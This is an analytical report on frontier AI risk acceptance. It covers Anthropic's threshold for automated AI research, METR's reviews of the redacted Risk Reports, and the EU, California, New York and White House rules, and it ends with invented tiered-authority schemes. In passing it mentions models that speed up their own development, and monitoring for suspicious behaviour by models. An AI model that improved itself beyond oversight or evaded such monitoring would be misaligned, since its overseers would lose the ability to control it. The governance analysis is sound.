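Doubling is important because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. The company treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects double the earlier rate of progress, and if automation plausibly explains much of the change and seems likely to bring still more acceleration. "Double" here means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year makes AI training nine times more effective, through three times as much computing power and three times better methods. A year at double speed would then bring:

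- 9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up in research from AI, but one that still fell short of doubling. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR worked out that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example that would mean:

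- 9^1.97 ≈ 76 times, against 81 at the threshold

No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those two numbers apart. METR's range, put through the same formula, runs from about 17 times to 729. The public statement described the central estimate accurately, but it presented a number practically at the threshold as simply below it. A small change in an uncertain estimate determined whether the company had to treat a threshold as crossed, just as it determined who had to sign for the aircraft fuel valve at one fire per million flight hours.

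METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Models can cross that threshold while the present risk is still low, because it is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement, before the models themselves become catastrophic.

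In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February version of this section of the reports did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published two reviews, one of the text as received and one accounting for Anthropic's planned changes, and recommended that readers use the first. Keeping both was right because readers can see what the people who approved the report had in front of them and what Anthropic added after criticism. The defective form for Larch 3 should stay on file for the same reason.

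Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, because techniques that double the speed of research would be very useful to a rival and could make the danger worse, but it also suits Anthropic commercially. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so the public knows roughly how much is missing but has to trust METR's reading of the redacted material.

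### Who decided that the threshold had been met?

Anthropic changed its public position on the threshold within about a week. At the start of November, it disclosed in the registration statement for its planned share sale (the S-1) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November the company stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

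No named person or body made this determination publicly. The policy uses the words "if we determine" and doesn't assign the task to a particular post. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive are the most likely candidates, because both approve the Risk Reports and the officer also interprets the policy. But the board could have made the decision, or lawyers could have pressed for it because investors were about to rely on the filing. Under US securities law, a company's top officers and most of its directors sign an S-1. By signing, they vouch for what the company tells investors, but they do not accept the risk of accelerating AI research.

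The wording about future models also affects when Anthropic must obtain a full outside review. That duty begins automatically only when Anthropic concludes that a model in a heavily redacted Risk Report has crossed this threshold. If the company crossed the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that none of its current models has crossed it and that the duty has not yet begun. This would be a poor reading, because the policy deliberately counts expected acceleration to give early warning. An auditor should want to know whether Anthropic has adopted this reading. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

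The threshold also brings in a list of company plans. Anthropic is to:

- carry out ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had already launched by April 2026
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings
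- become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- publish the results in Risk Reports, subject to external review

The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter than these plans. Under them, a developer at this level should make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal its models to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get round the rules on internal use. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level are well protected, it promises to match their protections, delaying development if necessary. Neither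 promise applies if several companies are close in capability and some are careless, although Anthropic may still choose to pause.

So a company can declare that AI research is accelerating dramatically without anyone new having to agree that it should continue. Under Anthropic's policy until 24 February 2026, crossing an earlier version of the threshold meant the company had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explained how it had reduced them. Two weeks before replacing that policy, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, while acknowledging that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

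Anthropic also clarified the definition in April and revised it again on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing. The revision is reasonable, and the company disclosed it. But changing a criterion so close to a result invites the suspicion that someone already knew whether the result would meet it, and only dated internal documents could remove that suspicion.

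In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the model's risk in automated research as low, partly because its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". But the policy's threshold compares progress with the period before AI contributed much to it, and a model can fit the current trend even if research is already moving twice as fast as it did then.

### What an auditor would have to see

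These documents are all public, and none is the sign-off itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may each have an internal form with a named signatory, a list of objections and an expiry date. In the two areas where METR could compare Anthropic's public account with a private one, monitoring and the speed of research, the private evidence was less reassuring. Two comparisons at one company do not establish a pattern, but they are a good reason for an auditor to start with the private files.

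| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who accepted the risk, and before exposure? | Dated approvals, set against the logs of when staff and customers first used the model |
| What did they know? | The exact version of the report they approved, with nothing redacted |
| Who disagreed? | Staff comments, with the replies, and whatever went to the board and the Trust |
| Did the safeguards exist? | System logs, such as those showing when the bioweapon filters were on |
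| Who declared the threshold met, and when did they first think so? | Drafts of the estimate and minutes of the decision, from before July to 10 November |
| Does the public version mislead? | Both versions side by side, with the reason for each redaction |

The third party that checks whether Anthropic follows its policy could ask for most of this evidence, but its job is to review procedure, not to judge whether the decisions were good.

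Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. On this view, auditing may not be the right place to start, and the urgent need is for outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence so that other scientists can judge the risk for themselves. This is a strong argument against auditing the rating, since confirming that Anthropic had written "low" on the proper form would not show whether the risk was low. It is a weaker argument against auditing the decision, because an auditor could already establish who signed, on what date, and after reading which objections.

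## Does any law say who must accept an AI risk?

None of the main laws and official commitments on frontier AI requires a more senior person to sign off on a more severe risk. The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to decide whether to accept a risk, but it doesn't specify who must decide. California and New York mostly require developers to publish their own procedures, and the White House has obtained voluntary promises of internal checks and outside audits. The US government has stricter rules for the AI that its own agencies use, but those rules don't require a more senior official to sign when the possible harm is worse.

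### Europe requires a decision

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers such as help with making biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, contains the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

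A company that declines to sign the Code must still obey the Act, but it may show that it complies by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignores it loses the simplest way to show that it complies with the Act. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, were due to follow a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

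The Code's section on risk acceptance, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to write down how they will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They normally do this with "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable, be based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not reached. Signatories must also outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. As in most developers' own frameworks, a higher tier changes the safeguards but doesn't change who signs off on the risk.

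Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The measure does not specify who determines this. If the risks are not determined to be acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The Code is stricter in one way than the US military's standard, under which an official may accept a risk in any cell of the matrix. A company following the Code may not go ahead with a risk that fails its criteria, however senior the person willing to sign. But the company writes the criteria, so a chief executive who wanted to release a model that failed them might try to change them first. The company would have to justify the new criteria, record the change and send the revised framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days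 of confirming it, so the office would at least know about the change.

The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests miss some of what a model can do or that attackers get round its safeguards. The company decides how large the margin should be. Almost any margin would have put the revised estimate for the aircraft fuel valve over the limit.

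### What a compliant acceptance section looks like

METR (2025) has published a safety framework template, based mainly on this chapter of the Code, that any company may copy. It puts the acceptance decision after identifying and analyzing risks, and has headings for models that are similarly safe to existing ones, the expected arrival of higher tiers, and timing. Some of the text is example wording and some is left blank. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code and does not necessarily represent METR's idea of a good framework.

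The table below fills in the main parts for Larch 3, the invented model that is good at finding software flaws. The tiers and dates are also invented.

| Part of the section | Invented entry | Does the Code require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Tier 1: explains known flaws. Tier 2: writes attacks on poorly defended systems. Tier 3: breaks into well-defended systems without human help. Larch 3 is at Tier 2 | Yes |
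| Safeguards at Tier 2 | Misuse filter, identity checks, and closure of accounts after a blocked attack | Yes, in outline |
| Criterion | The yearly chance of cutting off an essential service to more than 10,000 people must be below 1 in 100 | Yes. The company must explain how it judges acceptability |
| Safety margin | The company tests the top of its range, 1 in 200, against the criterion, not its central estimate of 1 in 5,000 | Yes, but the company chooses the size |
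| Next tier | A Tier 3 model is likely between June 2027 and March 2028 | Yes, with assumptions and uncertainties |
| Who accepts | The chief executive at Tiers 1 and 2. At Tier 3, the board must concur | No |

Adding the last row would take one sentence and would turn a set of capability tiers into authority tiers. The company could delete the row and still satisfy the measures on acceptance.

The forecast of the next tier may be more useful than it looks. If directors know that a Tier 3 model is probably six months away, they can commission an outside review and learn enough to question it. Otherwise they may first hear of the model when the product team wants to launch it.

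### The record and the people responsible for it

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report on each model. Under Measure 7.2, the report must include a "detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also explain whether outside input influenced the decision. OpenAI's rule that staff record what would undermine an acceptance closely matches this measure.

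The Model Report therefore covers several fields of a good acceptance record, including uncertainty, which the older standards mostly leave out. The company must update the report if one of the stated conditions is met. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is less than a month away. The Code does not require a signature, a record of dissent or an expiry date for the acceptance. A description of "how" the company decided might name the person who accepted the risk, or it might mention only that the company followed its internal governance process.

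The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The company does not need the Office's agreement to proceed.

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation". It also describes a model arrangement, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply:

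| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Owning and managing the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it, such as the head of research or product |
| Supporting and monitoring that management | An executive with no responsibility for that work, such as a chief risk officer |
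| Giving the board assurance that it is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and outside help as appropriate |

The four responsibilities do not include accepting the risk. The owner is the natural candidate to accept it, as under ISO/IEC 27001. But the owner may be the head of product, who probably wants the launch more than anyone else. The independent executive can warn against it, and the Code lists open challenge among the signs of a healthy risk culture, but neither provision gives that executive a veto.

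Owners may also delegate lower-level duties to managers of particular products or research areas, and no rule requires a more senior person to take responsibility when the possible harm is greater. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, the scrutiny and the detail of the documents should match the risk, but a company can meet that principle by giving a longer report to the same executive.

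### California and New York enforce the developer's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Under the Act, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most capable models (California Legislature, *SB 53*, summary). A developer is "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

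The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these procedures, which Brookings lists among the law's requirements as "internal governance systems." But the developer designs that governance, and could describe its approach by writing that a product manager reviews every assessment or that the full board does. The law allows for several tiers of dangerous capability but does not specify who must sign for any of them.

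SB 53 does make a developer's own rules enforceable. If a large developer fails to follow its published framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company behind Larch published the last row of the table above in its California framework and then released a Tier 3 model without the board's concurrence, it would breach state law as well as company policy. A violation would be much harder to show if the framework referred only to "appropriate governance", so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave out a rule as specific as the one in the table.

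California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The officer would have been vouching for the company's compliance, not accepting the risk from a particular model, and the minimum rank would have been the same however severe the risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The bill the legislature first passed would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's law contains neither provision, and the amended act closely follows that law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's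 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). As in California, the central duty is to publish a framework.

New York could still adopt more specific rules, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to file a yearly statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security. It could require a similar signature from AI developers, but signing a statement about compliance would again fall short of accepting a risk.

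### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that this works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees all of this and makes sure problems get fixed.

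The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball calls the American approach "self-regulatory" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines that it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

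- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap for its technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance

The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim to have" it meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

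None of the reported terms mentions who accepts a risk. The layers resemble banks' three lines of defence with a board committee on top, and they rest on the assumption that the company will fix any problem someone finds. But the company may be unable to fix it, or may decide that a fix would cost too much. For example, an auditor might report that a model's misuse filter fails one time in ten and that no better filter exists. The board committee should receive that report, but the reported terms do not settle whether the committee, the chief executive or the head of product may decide to keep selling the model.

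### When the government is the user

Federal agencies follow separate rules for the AI they use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agencies on the president's behalf, set out these rules in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that decides whether someone receives a disability benefit would probably qualify. The memorandum binds agencies but not the companies that develop the models, and it does not cover national security systems.

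Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system and complete a written impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects on the public and the findings of a reviewer who did not help develop the system. It must also document the acceptance of the risk. The assessment is closer to an acceptance record than anything California requires of a frontier developer, although the harm from a faulty benefits system would usually be much smaller than a frontier developer's worst case.

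An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must first consult other relevant officials and determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must also track waivers and report them to OMB. Strictly, a waiver excuses the agency from a safeguard and does not accept the resulting risk, but in practice the two are hard to separate, as they were when NASA waived its rule on backup seals.

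The Chief AI Officer decides on waivers regardless of whether a mistake by the system would delay a payment or kill someone. The officer is also supposed to promote the use of AI in the agency, so the person who can waive a safeguard has a reason to want the system running. Reporting waivers to OMB makes careless ones easier to notice, but a waiver can take effect without OMB's approval.

### Responsibility without rank

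| Instrument | Acceptance decision | Written record | Role | Higher rank for a more severe risk | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, against the company's own criteria | Model Report to the AI Office | Four responsibilities, with suggested posts | No | Voluntary, but a way to meet a binding law |
| SB 53 | Not required. The developer describes how it reviews assessments before deploying | Published framework | The developer chooses | No | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
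| RAISE Act | Much as in California | Published framework | Regulator may add rules | None in the California model | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | None reported | Reports to a board committee | Internal team, auditor and board committee | None reported | Voluntary |
| OMB M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI | Impact assessment | Chief AI Officer for waivers | No | Binding on federal agencies |

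All five instruments call for an organisation to make someone responsible for managing or checking AI risk. Where the severity of a risk matters, it mostly affects the amount of work involved. In a framework for bank examiners, OCC (2026) similarly suggests that "control intensity could increase with the potential consequences" of an AI agent's failure. This refers to stronger controls and closer human oversight, not a more senior signatory.

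Lawmakers may have avoided naming a rank for the same reason ISO did, which is that companies organise themselves differently. That reason is weaker for frontier AI than for a standard that workshops and charities also use. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. All of these companies presumably have a chief executive and some kind of board. EU law already specifies who must approve banks' borrower-rating systems, and that rule applies to far more companies than the safety chapter does.

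## Could tiers of authority work for frontier AI risks?

Tiers of authority could work for frontier AI risks, but a developer could not simply copy the US military's table. That table suits hazards that kill a few people at a time and have a record of past failures. The worst AI risks could kill millions, have little or no such record, and fall on people who take no part in the decision. Each of these problems has a possible remedy, but most remedies slow decisions or divide responsibility among more people.

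### OpenAI's table of 2022

OpenAI staff drew up a set of tiers several years before Nvidia published its own. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, described how OpenAI assessed the hazards of Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. They used probability levels like the military's, from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable), and widened the four severity categories to cover harms such as manipulation and discrimination. They then matched every cell of the matrix to a decision:

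| Decision | Cells |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop and fix immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable after management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

This table is stricter than the military's in one respect, because nobody may accept a risk in the top six cells.

A simplified example shows how mitigations could change who decided. Khlaaf and colleagues rated the danger of biased code as 2B, which is unacceptable. With controls such as usage policies and blocked outputs, they lowered it to 2C, which upper management could accept. They rated the danger that Codex would help someone build a weapon as 1E, because the model could handle only narrow tasks, and lowered it to 3E after limiting how fast and how much code users could generate. The second change is odd because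 such limits make a weapon harder to build, but a finished weapon would kill just as many people, so only the probability should fall. The change didn't affect who decided, since both ratings needed only management review. If the danger had started at 1D, the same two-category drop in severity would have meant that upper management no longer made the decision.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) recommended the military standard as a basis for AI risk assessment. Khlaaf argued that methods from hardware engineering fit AI less well because they assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates. The paper's appendix includes a similar matrix but does not specify who decides in each cell.

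Later work has focused on how a company should divide roles. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a named senior manager own each risk and that a senior committee make the main risk decisions. A chief risk officer would run the process and challenge those managers but would own no risks. The board would oversee management, and internal auditors would report to the board's audit committee. The proposal includes a process for escalating decisions quickly when a risk changes, but it does not require a more senior signatory for a larger risk.

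Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers against criteria based on that proposal. The median score for governance was 20 per cent. Most developers had a protocol for deciding whether to proceed, but it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. One exception was the South Korean company Naver, whose framework gave the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. A developer that adopted the best governance practices of its peers would have scored 75 per cent, so most of what the typical framework lacks already appears in another company's. The scores measure what companies had promised by 2025, and several have since rewritten their frameworks.

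### Ten million deaths can rank below one

In the military's top severity category, which covers anything from one death upwards, only the probability affects the risk level. An optional appendix to the Department of Defense standard defines a Remote probability as at least one in a million but below one in a thousand, and an Improbable one as anything lower. These bounds produce a strange result:

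| | Engineered pandemic | Fatal accident |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| Probability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Cell | Catastrophic, Improbable (1E) | Catastrophic, Remote (1D) |
| Risk level | Medium | Serious |
| Who accepts | Program manager | Program executive officer, if the user concurs |

The pandemic has 100,000 times as many expected deaths as the accident, yet a more junior person may accept the risk of it without anyone else's agreement.

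The risk analyst Tony Cox described this type of error in a 2008 paper on risk matrices. He wrote that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes rates the smaller risk higher. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. Frontier AI risks probably follow that pattern, ranging from wrong answers every day to a pandemic that may never happen.

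Defenders of matrices reply that matrices get people talking, bring some consistency to ratings and direct busy managers to the biggest problems. Even Cox called only for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, not for abolishing matrices. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to aid discussion, but a much weaker defence of using one to decide who may refuse a risk.

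*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) goes further than Cox, listing 24 problems and recommending fully quantitative methods instead. Those methods would rank the pandemic above the accident, but nobody has the believable probability for the pandemic that they would need.

A simpler remedy is to set the tier by severity alone. Any risk that could kill thousands would go to the top tier however unlikely it seemed, much as severe harms stay with senior leaders in New Zealand's example for computer systems. But almost any capable general-purpose model could contribute to a mass killing by some imaginable route. If every such route counted, directors would have to approve every minor update and would soon stop reading the files. The company would need a test of which routes are credible, and people would argue about that test instead of the probability. The company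 would also get no quicker decision for building better safeguards.

### Whoever sets the probability can choose the signatory

Engineers can estimate how often a fuel valve sticks by counting past failures, but the worst AI harms may have no past cases to count. Khlaaf (2023) calls the probability of AI failures an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

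The invented record for Larch 3, the model that finds software flaws, shows how much freedom this leaves. It put the yearly chance of an attack on a water utility between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 200. If such an attack killed at least one person, the military standard would rate the risk Serious at the lower figure and High at the upper one. A manager who wanted the less senior signatory could pick a number from the lower part of the range without writing anything false.

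The choice of unit gives the manager still more freedom. If an AI company measured probability per conversation, a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations would be Improbable, even though a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would cause it ten times a day.

Better estimates would help. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes borrowing a method from industries such as nuclear power, in which analysts break the path to an accident into steps and estimate each one. Critics can then see which step they disagree with. But errors multiply across steps. If analysts underestimate the probability of each of five steps by a factor of two, the final estimate is 32 times too low, which could easily move a risk down a level.

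Another remedy is to take the rating away from the people who want the launch. The chief risk officer's staff could set it, and the higher tier could apply when the estimates span two. An outside assessor would, in principle, be even more independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in many early audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Proposed fixes include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and having a regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list.

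Independent rating takes time, and only a few well-resourced organisations can do it rigorously. A rule that sent every doubtful case to them could create a queue. They would also know less about the model than the team that built it, so they would depend on that team for much of their evidence.

### Small risks that nobody adds up

A manager who cannot lower a risk's rating may be able to divide the risk. Khlaaf (2023) advises a separate assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, and lists 17 fields of use, including law, health and finance. Separate assessments are sensible, because a mistake in a hospital differs from one in a bank. Suppose, though, that in each field the model has a 0.9 in a million chance per year of causing a fatal accident. Each of these risks is Improbable and therefore Medium, so a program manager could accept all 17. Together they come to:

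- 17 × 0.9 in a million = 15.3 in a million

That total is Remote, which makes the combined risk Serious.

A company can also divide a risk over time, possibly without meaning to. If each monthly update makes a model 10 per cent more dangerous, no single update looks alarming, but after a year the risk has more than tripled (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one would miss this. Reviewers should instead compare each version with the one a senior person last accepted.

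Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to accept risks one at a time and either lack a rule for the total or leave it implicit. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the total as a budget, in which the company fixes how much risk it will take overall and each dangerous capability uses up part of that amount. Dividing a risk into 17 pieces would then gain nothing, because the pieces would still add up to the same total.

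It is difficult to decide which harms to count together in a risk budget. Deaths from a cyberattack can be added to deaths from a pandemic, but it is hard to see how either could be added to lost privacy or unfair hiring. Established practice in other industries sometimes allows a company to take more of one risk if it reduces another by at least as much. That could be unfair, because the people whom the reduction protects may not be the people who face the new danger. A budget also gives product teams a reason to submit low risk estimates as they compete for shares of it.

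### Who could refuse on the public's behalf?

Before a military official accepts a Serious or High risk, a user representative of equivalent rank must concur. NASA requires the consent of the people exposed. Most of the people a misused AI model might kill are not its users. They cannot consent individually, and no organisation represents them at the chief executive's level.

A government regulator is the obvious candidate. It could concur in the riskiest releases, as the user representative does, or it could set a limit in advance and leave individual decisions to the company. Campos and colleagues prefer regulators to set the limit, through a democratic process. They point to aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An advance limit causes less delay than a case-by-case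 veto, but checking compliance requires good probability estimates, and aviation has far better ones than AI does. In a case-by-case review, someone who examines the particular model can at least ask why the estimate should be believed.

Neither arrangement fully represents the public. A government may want a powerful model for its own armed forces or economy. A model that a company releases in California may also harm people in Lagos, who did not elect the regulator under either arrangement.

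The chief executive who signs for the risk is also responsible for the company's revenue. Campos and colleagues expect boards to take a longer view than managers under pressure to meet a deadline, and Anthropic already requires board approval when an argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision. But directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders, who also want revenue. Board approval therefore removes less of the conflict of interest than it appears to, unless some directors have a separate duty to the public.

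Adding signatories can also make each of them less careful. Suppose one careful reviewer, working alone, would miss a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time. Three equally careful and independent reviewers would all miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). But if each relaxes because the other two are checking, and misses it 70 per cent of the time, all three will miss it 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³). The company would then be slightly safer with one careful reviewer. Giving each signatory a different question reduces this danger. For example, the head of safety might answer for the test results, and an outside body for whether the public should bear the remaining risk.

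Delaying a model's release also harms people. Hospitals can use a model that finds software flaws to repair their systems, but those systems stay exposed until a committee meets to approve the release. Campos and colleagues propose doing most of the risk work before the final training run, when there is more time and less pressure to launch. This would shorten the wait before release, though some dangers become visible only once the model exists.

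### Three releases under one scheme

The following scheme is an illustration, not a recommendation. The company, the models and all the figures are invented.

| Tier | Worst credible harm from one event, ignoring safeguards | Who accepts | Who must concur | Limit on the tier's total yearly chance | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 10 deaths | Head of product | Head of safety | 1 in 10 | 2 days |
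| 2 | 10 to 999 deaths | Chief executive | Chief risk officer | 1 in 1,000 | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 1,000 deaths or more | Board | Public panel appointed by a regulator | 1 in 100,000 | 2 months |

The chief risk officer's staff set the tier, and safeguards cannot lower it. To check the limit, they add up the top of the estimated range for every model in use. A release that would take the total for Tier 1 or 2 over its limit needs the signatures of the next tier up. Nobody may accept a release that would take the Tier 3 total over its limit. The rules also cover a model's first use inside the company, because developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how companies make those decisions.

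The company wants to release three models:

| Release | Worst credible harm | Added yearly chance: best estimate (top of range) | Expected deaths a year, best estimate | Military risk level, best estimate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel, which summarises medicine leaflets | 1 death from a wrong dose | 1 in 200 (1 in 50) | 0.005 | High | 1 |
| Rowan, an update to a coding agent | 800 deaths after hospital networks fail | 1 in 100,000 (1 in 20,000) | 0.008 | Serious | 2 |
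| Yew, which designs proteins | 10 million deaths from an engineered virus | 1 in 10 million (1 in 50,000) | 1 | Medium | 3 |

The military matrix ranks the three releases in the reverse order of the deaths expected from each. Under it, the head of acquisition for an armed service would decide whether to accept the risk from the leaflet tool, while a program manager would decide for the virus.

The company's other Tier 1 products have a combined yearly chance of 1 in 20, so adding Hazel's 1 in 50 brings the total to 7 in 100, below the limit. The head of product accepts the risk, the head of safety concurs, and the decision takes two days.

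The Tier 2 models already in use have a total of 9.8 in 10,000. Rowan's 0.5 in 10,000 would take it to 10.3, just over the limit of 10, so the release would need the board and the public panel, although Rowan's product team argues that the update adds almost nothing. To avoid a two-month wait, the company retires an old model that accounts for 2 in 10,000. The total falls to 8.3, and the chief executive can sign once the chief risk officer concurs. The limit has made the company safer, but customers who relied on the old model have lost it. The limit has also brought back the problem of convenient estimates, since an estimate of 0.1 in 10,000 for Rowan would have kept the total within the limit without retiring anything.

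Yew fails at first. The best estimate of its risk is far below the Tier 3 limit, but the top of the range is twice the limit, so even the board is not allowed to accept the risk. The company offers the model to 40 vetted laboratories instead of the public, and the chief risk officer's staff lower the top of the range to 1 in 200,000. Yew is the company's only Tier 3 model, so the total now meets the limit. After two months the panel concurs and the board accepts the risk. Vaccine researchers outside the 40 laboratories go without the model. If a rival had released an equally capable model without safeguards in the meantime, denying them access would have done very little to protect the public.

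The scheme also repeats the military standard's mistake at a higher level. The limits for Tiers 1 and 2 each allow at most about one expected death a year. Tier 3 has no upper bound on the size of the harm, so for a harm on Yew's scale its limit allows 100 expected deaths a year (10 million × 1 in 100,000). Holding Yew to one expected death a year would require a limit of 1 in 10 million. Yew's best risk estimate would only just meet that limit. The top of its range would exceed the limit fiftyfold even with access restricted to the 40 laboratories, and no test could show which figure was right.
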